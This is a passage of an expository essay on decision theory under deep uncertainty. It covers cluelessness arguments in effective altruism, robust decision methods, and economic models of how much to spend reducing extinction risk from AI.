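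Greaves thinks other cases are complex, meaning that we have particular reasons to expect good effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no way of weighing them against each other. These reasons are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

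### A wish or a bed net

Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 it arranged for a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia to spend a day in San Francisco fighting pretend crime as Batman's sidekick. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets treated with insecticide. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that this foundation saved the lives of children under five for about $4,500 each.

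The effects of this choice are hard to assess, though it seems easy, especially to effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money. Saving children's lives will affect the size of the population. Some evidence suggests that it will make the future population larger and some that it will make it smaller, and people disagree about which would be better. Private money for bed nets may also have political effects on public health services, which are just as hard to assess. Mogensen thinks that giving each of these effects a single exact probability would greatly understate how little we know.

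Kollin and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Saving the child from malaria is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The outcome for future people is worth 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the total expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If she pays for bed nets, population growth might raise that chance, and her evidence is compatible with anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The total is 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15 if the chance is 0.3, and 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60 if it is 0.8. Since 6 lies between 15 and −60, she has no preference under maximality and may give to either charity.

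The bed nets lose their advantage once the chance of running out rises from 0.3 to more than 0.36. A real donation would change such a chance by a tiny amount, but there may be so many future people that even a tiny change outweighs one child's life. Mogensen argues that maximality is too plausible to dismiss, though he does not claim it is the correct rule. He concludes that we have no convincing decision theory that gives weight to the long-term future, accounts for how uncertain we are about it, and still ranks charities as effective altruists usually do.

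### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen could at least list the effects that worried him. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that we have never thought of many of the consequences of our actions, or have only a vague idea of them. He calls this unawareness. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to make the world better for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. When he restated it in 2026, he divided it into three premises:

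- The normative premise is about what would justify an impartial altruist in preferring A to B. It is not enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. She needs a reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, with the same evidence but able to think through every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that her ideal self would rank A higher than B, lower or level with it.
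- The empirical premise is that our understanding of the consequences really is that coarse, for every pair of actions.

It follows that an impartial altruist has no justified preference between any two actions.

The empirical premise is the boldest, and DiGiovanni supports it partly with examples from history. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. She might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. DiGiovanni adds a recent example. Warning people about the dangers of advanced AI once seemed clearly good, but the warnings may have encouraged some people to found companies that build it. If later discoveries have so often reversed people's judgement of what was good for the world, we should expect more such discoveries.

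One objection is that the argument would also undermine everyday decisions. People are justified in eating a sandwich even though they haven't thought of everything that might happen when they do. DiGiovanni replies that we understand how sandwiches affect people and have eaten many safely. We have no such understanding of what a donation will do over the next thousand years, and no record of similar attempts with known results. Critics answer that this is a difference of degree. If past experience can justify a belief about a new sandwich, weaker experience should justify a weaker belief about the future. That is a good reason to reject a sharp line between the two cases, but the belief about the future may still be too weak to determine which of two actions is better.

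### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Many people's first thought is that consequences nobody has imagined are as likely to be good as bad, and so should cancel out in expectation, even if they don't balance in fact. Suppose a friend has hidden two piles of weights and asks which is heavier. You would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but with no information about either, you have no reason to pick one over the other. An altruist could treat unimagined consequences the same way and base her choice on the ones she can estimate.

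This works for Kühberger's rescue, and perhaps for any consequence we know nothing about. It works less well when we have reasons on both sides. If those reasons balanced exactly, any small addition would tip them. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't tell whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a pause, and she gives their opinion some weight. If another 6,000 sign, she has slightly more evidence in favour, but it would be strange if those signatures settled a question that all the earlier arguments had left open. A critic could accept that the signatures should move her very slightly towards a pause, but reply that her opinion will shift much more each time she thinks about the subject. DiGiovanni and the critic would then disagree about whether she has an unstable opinion or no opinion.

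### Best guesses and forecasting records

Another reply is that the altruist has to do something. If someone forced her to state the probability that a pause would help, she would give a number. She would base it on everything she has read and half remembers, including reasons she couldn't put into words. Such a judgement may be sound even if nobody can explain it, just as mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. It seems perverse for her to ignore that number when making the decision.

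Being forced to choose does not show that the altruist had a preference. A diner who can't decide between two dishes will order one if the waiter insists, and might well have ordered the other a minute later. If the altruist's decision depends on whether her number is above or below 0.5, and it would have been 0.4 before lunch and 0.6 after, then the number is a poor reason for the decision. DiGiovanni denies only that the number gives her a justified preference, so she may still use it to make up her mind if she has nothing better.

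She would have a better basis for her guess if guesses like hers had a good record. Some people forecast political events much more accurately than chance, using exact probabilities, even though political events also have causes that nobody thought of in advance. Forecasters can usefully estimate when a war will end without being able to list everything that might end it. If guesses about the long-term effects of our actions are even slightly better than chance, following them should do more good than ignoring them.

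But we know political forecasters do well because someone checked their forecasts against events. Nobody has checked, or will be able to check, a forecast of the total value of an action's consequences. DiGiovanni adds that intuitions about these consequences may be systematically wrong as well as imprecise, so we can't assume they are better than chance. The forecasting record does support probabilities for events over the next few years, such as a storm surge or the failure of a safety system. It therefore helps the altruist with some steps in her reasoning, but not with the final judgement of whether an action does more good than harm.

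### The 2026 competition

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, ran an essay competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument. The call for entries, PhilEvents' *CFP*, allowed contestants to attack a premise, deny that the conclusion follows, or accept it and say what an impartial altruist should do anyway. The organisers offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a truly original solution. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays arrived. The judges gave the first prize of $2,500 to Elliott Thornley and joint second prizes of $1,500 to Magnus Vinding and to a writer who uses the name Impartial Partially. They did not award the large prize because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

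The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. Clifton co-wrote the bracketing paper and works for Macroscopic Ventures, which paid for the prizes. All three judges had already published arguments for taking cluelessness seriously, so their not being persuaded is weak evidence that DiGiovanni is right. Their comments on each essay are more informative.

**Thornley's coins.** Thornley argued that an altruist can justify some preferences even if she accepts DiGiovanni's view of probabilities. Suppose a surge will strike the town from either the west or the north, and the probability that it comes from the west could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. A west wall would save 100 million if the surge came from the west and nothing otherwise, and a north wall would do the same for the north. A low wall along the whole coast would cost the same as either and save 2 million whichever way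 the surge came. The west wall would save only 1 million in expectation if the probability of a westerly surge is 1 per cent, and so would the north wall if it is 99 per cent. Under maximality, the council therefore does not prefer either of them to the low wall.

But the council could toss a coin to decide which high wall to build. Whatever the probability of a westerly surge, the coin gives an even chance of picking the right wall, so the plan is worth 50 million. That is better than the low wall under every probability in the set, so on DiGiovanni's own principles the council should prefer the coin toss. Thornley's general point is that, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best under any probability in the set, some random mixture of the other options is better under all of them. (One assumption is that the set includes any average of its probabilities.) But if an option is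 uniquely best under some probability in the set, no alternative, random or not, can be better under all of them.

Thornley therefore proposes that altruists avoid options that are not best under any probability in the set, and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one probability. They could find such an option by maximising expected value with the probability they would give if forced to name one. This is close to the ordinary advice, although they may use a different probability from the set for each decision.

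Clifton thought this a neat argument but had three doubts. First, an option can be best under one probability and terrible under others. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future, while on another the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral views. Second, he doubts that we can tell in practice which options are best under some probability. Thornley's test is whether reflection could ever lead someone to rank an option above slight variations on it. Thornley argues that a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish fails, because nobody could conclude by reflection alone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. But almost any sum given to almost any charity would fail too. Third, Clifton questions whether anyone must prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, the council plans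 to build one particular wall, and it does not prefer that to the low wall. Raiffa's coin toss for Ellsberg's urn raised the same problem.

**Vinding's degrees of preference.** Vinding criticised maximality itself. Suppose 99 engineers agree that a moderate surge has a probability of 20 per cent and an extreme one 10 per cent. A hundredth agrees about the moderate surge but gives the extreme one 42 per cent. The partial defence is still better than the full barrier by everyone's figures. If the hundredth engineer raises her estimate to 43 per cent, then under maximality the council no longer prefers the partial defence, even though the other 99 still consider it far better.

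A defender of maximality can say that the set should contain only the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. That includes 43 per cent if the evidence leaves it open, however few people believe it. If her estimate is unreasonable, the council should exclude it. But nobody can say exactly where reasonable estimates end, and under maximality a tiny shift in that boundary can remove a preference altogether.

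Vinding suggested that preferences should come in degrees instead. One of his formulas compares two options by subtracting the midpoint of one's range of expected values from the midpoint of the other's, then dividing by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. With all three groups of engineers, the partial defence ranges from −68 to −26, so its midpoint is −47 and its half-width is 21. Building nothing ranges from −130 to −25, with a midpoint of −77.5 and a half-width of 52.5. The full barrier is always −60, so its half-width is 0. The partial defence then scores (−47 + 77.5) / (21 + 52.5), or about 0.41, against building nothing, and 13/21, or about 0.62, against the barrier. A score of 1 would mean that the ranges just touched. Maximality permits all three options, but this formula moderately favours the partial defence.

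Mogensen took the objections to maximality seriously but was unsure how to understand the alternative, since the rule answers a yes-or-no question about whether to prefer A to B. Clifton pointed out that the formula violates independence. Adding the same extra consequences to both options can reverse their order, because it can change which probabilities give the highest and lowest values. He was more worried that the edges of the set are too vague for altruists to calculate any score. The formula works well enough in the town's case, where three groups of engineers supply the edges. But nobody could say whether the range for a donation's total consequences ends at −60 or −6,000, and the midpoint would depend on the answer.

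### Setting aside what we cannot judge

Most people choosing between the wish and the bed nets would ignore the effects on future populations, because they have no idea what those effects will be. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this instinct into a theory called bracketing, which has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each person separately, sets aside anyone for whom she can't say which option is better, and adds up the expected gains and losses of the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she can compare the options, and bases her choice on what is best for them as a group.

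In the charity example, both versions favour the bed nets. She knows that the nets are better by 10 for the child at risk of malaria and that the wish is better by 1 for the sick child. She has no view about future people, so she leaves them out.

The versions can also disagree. Suppose a flood channel would cost the town 1 million, save one of two villages 10 million and cost the other 5 million. Nobody knows which village would gain, and the probability that it is the northern one could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, so the council can't say whether the channel would be good or bad for either village. Under bottom-up bracketing, the council sets both villages aside and rejects the channel because of its cost to the town. Under top-down bracketing, it counts everyone together and approves the channel, because the villages' combined gain of 5 million exceeds the town's cost by 4 million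 whichever village benefits. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

Impartial Partially defended the bottom-up version in the competition. The essay argued that we care about the good because we care about particular people, so only their individual interests give us reasons. If one person has a definite complaint against an option and nobody else has a definite complaint against the alternative, we shouldn't overrule her for the sake of a total. DiGiovanni said it had moved him towards this view. The view still seems hard to accept in the flood channel case, where the council would give up a guaranteed gain of 4 million because it can't name the village that would benefit.

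Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Each comparison may leave out different people, so A may be better than B for the people counted in that comparison, B better than C for a second group, and C better than A for a third. An agent with these preferences might give up something of value in a series of trades, like the professor with his three contracts. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for series of choices, which they say avoids this problem.

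They think bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant future, but DiGiovanni is less sure that it gives any guidance. Bed nets will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If the donor can identify effects on both groups, she can't set them aside as unknown and must again weigh them against each other. Mogensen raised a related difficulty. Our choices affect who is born, so whether an option is worse for anyone can depend on how we decide who counts as the same person in two possible futures. The charity example avoided these problems by treating all future people as a single beneficiary.

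### What the argument does to fear

DiGiovanni's argument is also a problem for people who act on the worst case instead of calculating expected values. Suppose an official fears that advanced AI will cause human extinction, and wants governments to pause its development. Comparing only the worst outcomes produces a tie, as it does with policies against pandemics, because extinction is possible with or without a pause. Under maxmin expected utility she would have to compare the lowest expected value of each option, and she can't do that if the edges of her set of probabilities are as vague as Clifton thinks. A pause might also make extinction more likely, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead, so to recommend it as a precaution she needs some reason to believe that it would lower the danger by more than it raised it. DiGiovanni denies that she has one if she is considering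 the total consequences for everyone.

If the argument is sound, her opponents cannot justify continuing development by its expected benefits to humanity either. They also cannot treat doing nothing as the safe choice, because inaction has unknown consequences too.

The argument is much weaker against people with narrower aims. A council that wants to protect its own residents over the next fifty years does not need to know how its sea wall will affect the year 3000. It has tide records and engineers who understand how walls fail. An official who wanted to protect people alive today could also look for evidence about the next few decades, though she would find less about AI than the council has about storms.

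DiGiovanni also accepts that other moral reasons, which do not depend on the total consequences for the universe, still apply. An engineer who has promised the council an honest report on the sea wall should still write one, and a person who sees a child in pain still has reason to help.

Separating them from consequences altogether is harder. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes one judge's view that any plausible morality must give some weight to consequences. If a rescuer can save either two drowning children or one, and nothing else distinguishes the choices, she should save two. But each child's life will affect the future in ways nobody can predict, as Kühberger's story shows. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument has to explain why the second child's life should count in this choice when those later effects do not. Bracketing is one attempt to explain this, which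 is a reason to keep working on it despite the serious faults in its present versions.

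## Computer models and cost-benefit models

Someone who can't justify a probability can still work out what would follow if it were 1 per cent, 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Analysts use computer models in this way when people dispute the inputs. The results can show that one policy is best whoever is right, or they can show which dispute the decision depends on. But every result depends on the model's assumptions. If a model misrepresents how sea walls fail, for example, its answers may be wrong for every probability, and running it more times won't correct them.

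### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how it works. In outline, analysts:

1. build a model of the problem and list the policies to compare;
2. set a plausible range for each uncertain input and run every policy through many combinations of inputs, each of which counts as one possible future;
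3. search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails;
4. revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

The council could do this on a small scale. Its engineers expected the partial defence to let through 90 million of damage in an extreme surge. Suppose they now admit that the figure could be 50, 90, 130 or 170 million, while hydrologists put the chance of an extreme surge at 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent. Everyone still accepts a 20 per cent chance of a moderate surge. Combining the four damage figures with the five probabilities gives 20 futures. For each future, the table shows how far the expected cost of the partial defence exceeds the lowest expected cost among the three options.

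| Chance of extreme surge | 50 million let through | 90 million | 130 million | 170 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 27 | 47 |

If the council accepts any option that comes within 10 million of the cheapest, the partial defence is acceptable in 17 of the 20 futures, building nothing is acceptable in 8, and the full barrier in 6. The partial defence is unacceptable only when extreme surges are common and the wall lets through a lot of water. In a real study with dozens of inputs, a computer searches for the conditions that make an option unacceptable.

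To avoid this failure, the council might build the partial defence on stronger foundations, for 25 million instead of 20. It could later raise the defence to a full barrier for another 40 million if measurements show that this would cost less than the damage it would prevent. If the measurements come in time, this plan is acceptable in all 20 futures and never costs more than 5.5 million above the cheapest option. But a surge may come before the measurements are useful, so the analysts should add futures in which the council learns too late and test the plan again.

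In an early application, published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert compared three ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Their model simulated many energy users whose decisions affected the economy and one another. They knew some inputs well, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but could only set a range for others, such as how much higher energy prices slow economic growth. There were far too many combinations of inputs to run, so they used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 to represent the rest. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy and measured each policy's regret.

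Combining the tax with subsidies could work better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies brought increasing returns as their use grew or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combined policy was better if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy had such features. A government could use that result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

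Showing that the method leads to better decisions in the long run is harder. Its developers accept that this needs testing, but according to Mogensen and Thorstad, studies so far have examined how people use the tools and what they think of them. Nobody has yet been able to observe how policies chosen this way turn out over many decades.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a related method called info-gap theory. Analysts start from a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before each option stops being good enough. The council's best guess might be a 10 per cent chance of an extreme surge, and it might accept an expected cost of up to 50 million. The partial defence, as first described, would then stay within that limit until the chance of a surge reached 31 per cent. Building nothing would exceed the limit above 15 per cent, and the full barrier would exceed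 it whatever the chance. The council would therefore choose the partial defence.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this is a search around a guess that may be worthless under deep uncertainty. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the council learns little from how the options perform near 10 per cent. Ben-Haim replies that the search can extend any distance from the guess and does not assume that the truth is close to it. This answers part of the objection, but the search for each option still stops at its first failure, so an option that failed only at 12 per cent would rank below one that failed everywhere above 15 per cent.

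### Choosing what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Both methods combine satisficing with robustness, though Lempert and his colleagues often present their method as a way to think through a decision rather than a rule for making it. Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a decision rule. In one version, the agent chooses the option that is good enough under the largest share of the probability assignments consistent with her evidence.

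The rule is attractive because an option that looks best under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad think maxmin expected utility and maximality also give a few assignments too much influence, such as that of Vinding's hundredth engineer.

They compare the probability assignments to voters. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the most assignments, which resembles an election in which each voter names one candidate. This gives a tie in the council's case, because each of the three groups of engineers has figures that favour a different option. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate she finds acceptable. If the council accepts expected costs of up to 60 million, the barrier gets three votes and the other options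 get two each.

Approval voting avoids vote-splitting. If 60 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax with subsidies and 40 per cent favour a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40 per cent to 30 per cent for each version. Under approval voting, voters can support both versions, so the combined policy need not lose. This matters for policy analysis because almost any option can be divided into slightly different versions.

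This benefit requires a standard for "good enough" that does not depend on which options are available. Robust Decision Making usually measures regret, so it usually lacks this benefit. The insurer's policy, for example, changed the council's choice under minimax regret even though the policy was rejected. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret because decision makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes, because a climate disaster that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

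However, someone has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can change the result. If the council accepts costs of up to 50 million instead of 60, the barrier gets no votes, while the partial defence and building nothing get two each. At 70 million, the barrier and the partial defence tie with three votes each.

The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add chances of 60 and 70 per cent to the council's table. The partial defence is now acceptable in 19 of 28 futures instead of 17 of 20, and the full barrier in 14 of 28 instead of 6 of 20, even though there is no new evidence. Counting every future once has much the same effect as giving them all equal probability, which supporters of the method wanted to avoid.

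Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer for sets of probability assignments. If the evidence doesn't make any single assignment correct, weighting the assignments is not the same as estimating each one's chance of being correct. They think this answer is much less convincing when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. They reach no final verdict on robust satisficing, and they note that another voting method might be better than approval voting.

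### A contest between decision rules

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis used a simulated betting game to compare how well different players decide. The players do not know how often a coin lands heads. Before each bet, they see four new tosses, and the computer picks a random price between 0 and 1. They can pay that price for a bet that returns 1 on heads, pay 1 minus the price for a bet that returns 1 on tails, or abstain. If a player's credence in heads is p, the expected profit is p minus the price for the heads bet and the price minus p for the tails bet.

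Each test had 1,000 games. The researchers used coins that landed heads 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and gave every player the same tosses and prices. One player, Stan, was a standard Bayesian, with a single probability for each outcome. He began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so after seeing some tosses his credence in heads was

(number of heads + 1) / (number of tosses + 2).

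Stan then chose the option with the highest expected profit. The other players used sets of probabilities, some of which initially favoured heads and some tails, and updated each one as they saw more tosses. There is no standard decision rule for such players, so the researchers tried nine.

Suppose a player's set of probabilities for heads includes one that starts at 0.9 and another that starts at 0.1, each held as firmly as if it came from ten earlier tosses. After four heads in a row, they rise to about 0.93 and 0.36, while Stan's credence is 0.83. At a price of 0.6, Stan bets on heads, but a player who bets only when every probability in her set favours the bet will abstain.

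Stan's average profit across the games and coins was significantly higher than any rival's. He beat them consistently when the coin was strongly biased. With other coins, some of them matched him, but none did better. Stan was also best at avoiding an overall loss, although people often recommend imprecise probabilities as the more cautious approach. Abstaining cost nothing directly, but players who abstained earned less profit to cover their later losses.

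Radzvilas and colleagues think players with imprecise probabilities face a dilemma, because a wider set of probabilities represents their ignorance better but worsens their results by making them slower to use new evidence. This is a serious objection to the claim that imprecision is safer. But the game favours people who learn quickly. The players know that every toss has the same chance of heads, they see thousands of tosses, and no single loss can ruin them. The council has none of these advantages, and neither does anyone facing a single danger of extinction.

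### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has built simple models of decisions about AI in which extinction is possible. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers how long society should use an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everyone. If consumption grows at a rate g and the yearly risk is δ, then after T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Giving extinction a utility of zero, society chooses T to maximise

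e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Another year of AI is worth having as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk to life. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones assumes a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

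With growth of 10 per cent a year and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If utility is 6 + ln c, with today's consumption set at 1, then v is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If utility is 7 − 1/c, then v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher than today. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

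At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once on either assumption. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones calls the two yearly risks he uses "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that line.

People who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to use the AI. With the second utility function, someone living on half the average consumption has a v of 2.5. She would want to use the AI even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, while the average person would want to stop it. Under the same function, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so it would justify at most a one-off 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

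Jones finds an important exception if AI also helps people live longer. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year can expect to live about 100 more years. If AI halved that chance, she could expect about 200. To maximise her expected years of life, she should accept any one-off risk of extinction below 50 per cent in exchange. According to Jones, large risks can remain acceptable in such cases even if the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. The decision may therefore depend on medical progress, which is as hard to predict as the risk of extinction.

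### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with a rough calculation. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent.

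In the full model, society divides its income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, with c + x = y.

V is the value of people's remaining lives if they survive, and β reduces it because it lies in the future. The risk of extinction is a one-off danger at the end of a period, which Jones takes to be ten years:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

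With no spending the risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The effectiveness of spending, α, depends on how much of that removable risk one year's entire GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ is one half, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, which makes α about 6.9. The remaining life of an average 40-year-old is worth about 180 years of consumption today, or about 122 after allowing for the ten-year wait and for discounting. With income set at 1, the best x satisfies

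e^(6.9x) = 6.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − x)².

The last factor reflects the growing pain of giving up consumption. The solution is about 0.158, so society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
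| Risk without spending is 0.1% | 0 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

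The best share of GDP to spend rises steeply with the assumed risk at first, then more slowly. With the other baseline values, Jones's equation implies no spending at all below a risk of about 0.24 per cent, and about 33 per cent of GDP at a risk of 5 per cent. Someone who trusts the rest of the model but can only say that the risk is between 0.1 and 5 per cent could therefore justify spending anything from nothing to a third of GDP. Greater effectiveness can raise or lower the best share, because spending that hardly works isn't worth much, but if it works very well, a smaller amount is enough.

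Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. With a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. The simulations show that many combinations of inputs justify substantial spending. But the averages depend on Jones's decision to make every value in each range equally likely, which has the same weakness as the principle of indifference.

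The formula also assumes that spending can never make extinction more likely, but some spending on safety might help developers build dangerous systems faster. The recommended share is therefore a budget for effective safety work, and a government would still have to find out which work is effective.

### The case for public spending and its critics

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, made a broader case in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that economists usually study disasters from which people recover, while extinction ends all later consumption and well-being. He writes total welfare as the expected value of

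∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt,

where ρ is the discount rate and S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c for a time. Extinction sets S to zero for good.

Leigh uses Jones's results to argue that heavy spending can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. He gives Jones's baseline as above 8 per cent of GDP, but the baseline is 15.8 per cent, and Leigh's figure is close to the average across the simulations. If future people do count, the discount rate becomes very important. Leigh points out that at 5 per cent a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. At 1 per cent, it is worth about 145.

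Leigh also explains why societies may spend too little on safety. A country that pays for safety protects every other country, so each has a reason to let others pay. Companies keep much of the profit from more capable AI but would bear only a fraction of the losses from a catastrophe. People not yet born cannot vote or buy protection. He thinks uncertainty strengthens the case for precautions, because nobody could learn from extinction and try again.

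In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that the usual value of a life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI with asteroids, and roughly estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid destroying the country within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use.

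Chevalier suggests three possible explanations: the public may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, people may find tiny risks hard to judge, and countries may leave the expense to others. The last two fit Leigh's argument, since they would make actual spending a poor guide to what people want. She adds that AI is a harder case than asteroids, because a country that holds back gives up immediate economic gains, and others may respond by taking more risk.

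Thorstad, Mogensen's co-author, has raised a different objection to arguments that rely on a vast future. Suppose each century of human life has the same value and the chance of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, including this one. Humanity would then survive four centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. A higher risk does not make removing it for one century more valuable, because the same risk in later centuries shortens the future that could be saved.

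The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds an expected 2,000 centuries to humanity's future. Those who expect an enormous benefit from safety work therefore need a reason to think that humanity will become very safe if it survives the present period. Thorstad also argues that common estimates leave out other dangers that would remain, and assume that future populations will grow to fill the available space when they might shrink.

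His objection weakens Leigh's appeal to trillions of future people more than it weakens Jones's baseline, which counts only the remaining lives of people already alive. Both arguments require the risk to be large enough and safety spending to work, but Leigh's also requires the danger to pass. Models like these can show how much the answer depends on each assumption, but evidence for the assumptions has to come from elsewhere.

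## Laboratory experiments on fear and choice

In Jones's model, the best safety budget depends heavily on the assumed risk of extinction. Fear may depend much less on probability, as with the councillor who saw the harbour flood as a child. If so, people who act on fear will often choose differently from people who maximise expected value. Psychologists have studied when this happens and whether the choices made from fear are worse.

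### Risk as feelings

Most theories of choice allow only for feelings that a person expects to have later. Someone deciding whether to bet, for example, may consider how much she would regret losing, and defenders of expected utility add such regret to Allais's outcomes. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) distinguish these anticipated emotions from anticipatory emotions, such as the dread she feels while deciding. They hypothesise that anticipatory emotions affect behaviour directly and often conflict with the person's own judgement of the risk, and that when the two conflict, the emotion often determines what she does.

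Judgments of a risk and feelings about it conflict because they have different causes. Someone judging a risk mainly considers how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. Her feelings also depend on how vividly she can picture it, how soon it might happen and whether she has been through something similar, and they hardly change with its probability. Many people fear flying more than driving, although they know a car crash is more likely. A sudden noise can frighten someone before she knows what made it. When researchers electrically stimulated areas of the brain involved in fear, people reported strong foreboding, though nothing around them had changed. One compared it to entering a long, dark tunnel.

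The hypothesis also implies that people can be too calm. A resident who moved to the town last year and has never seen a flood may feel nothing about a one in ten chance of an extreme surge.

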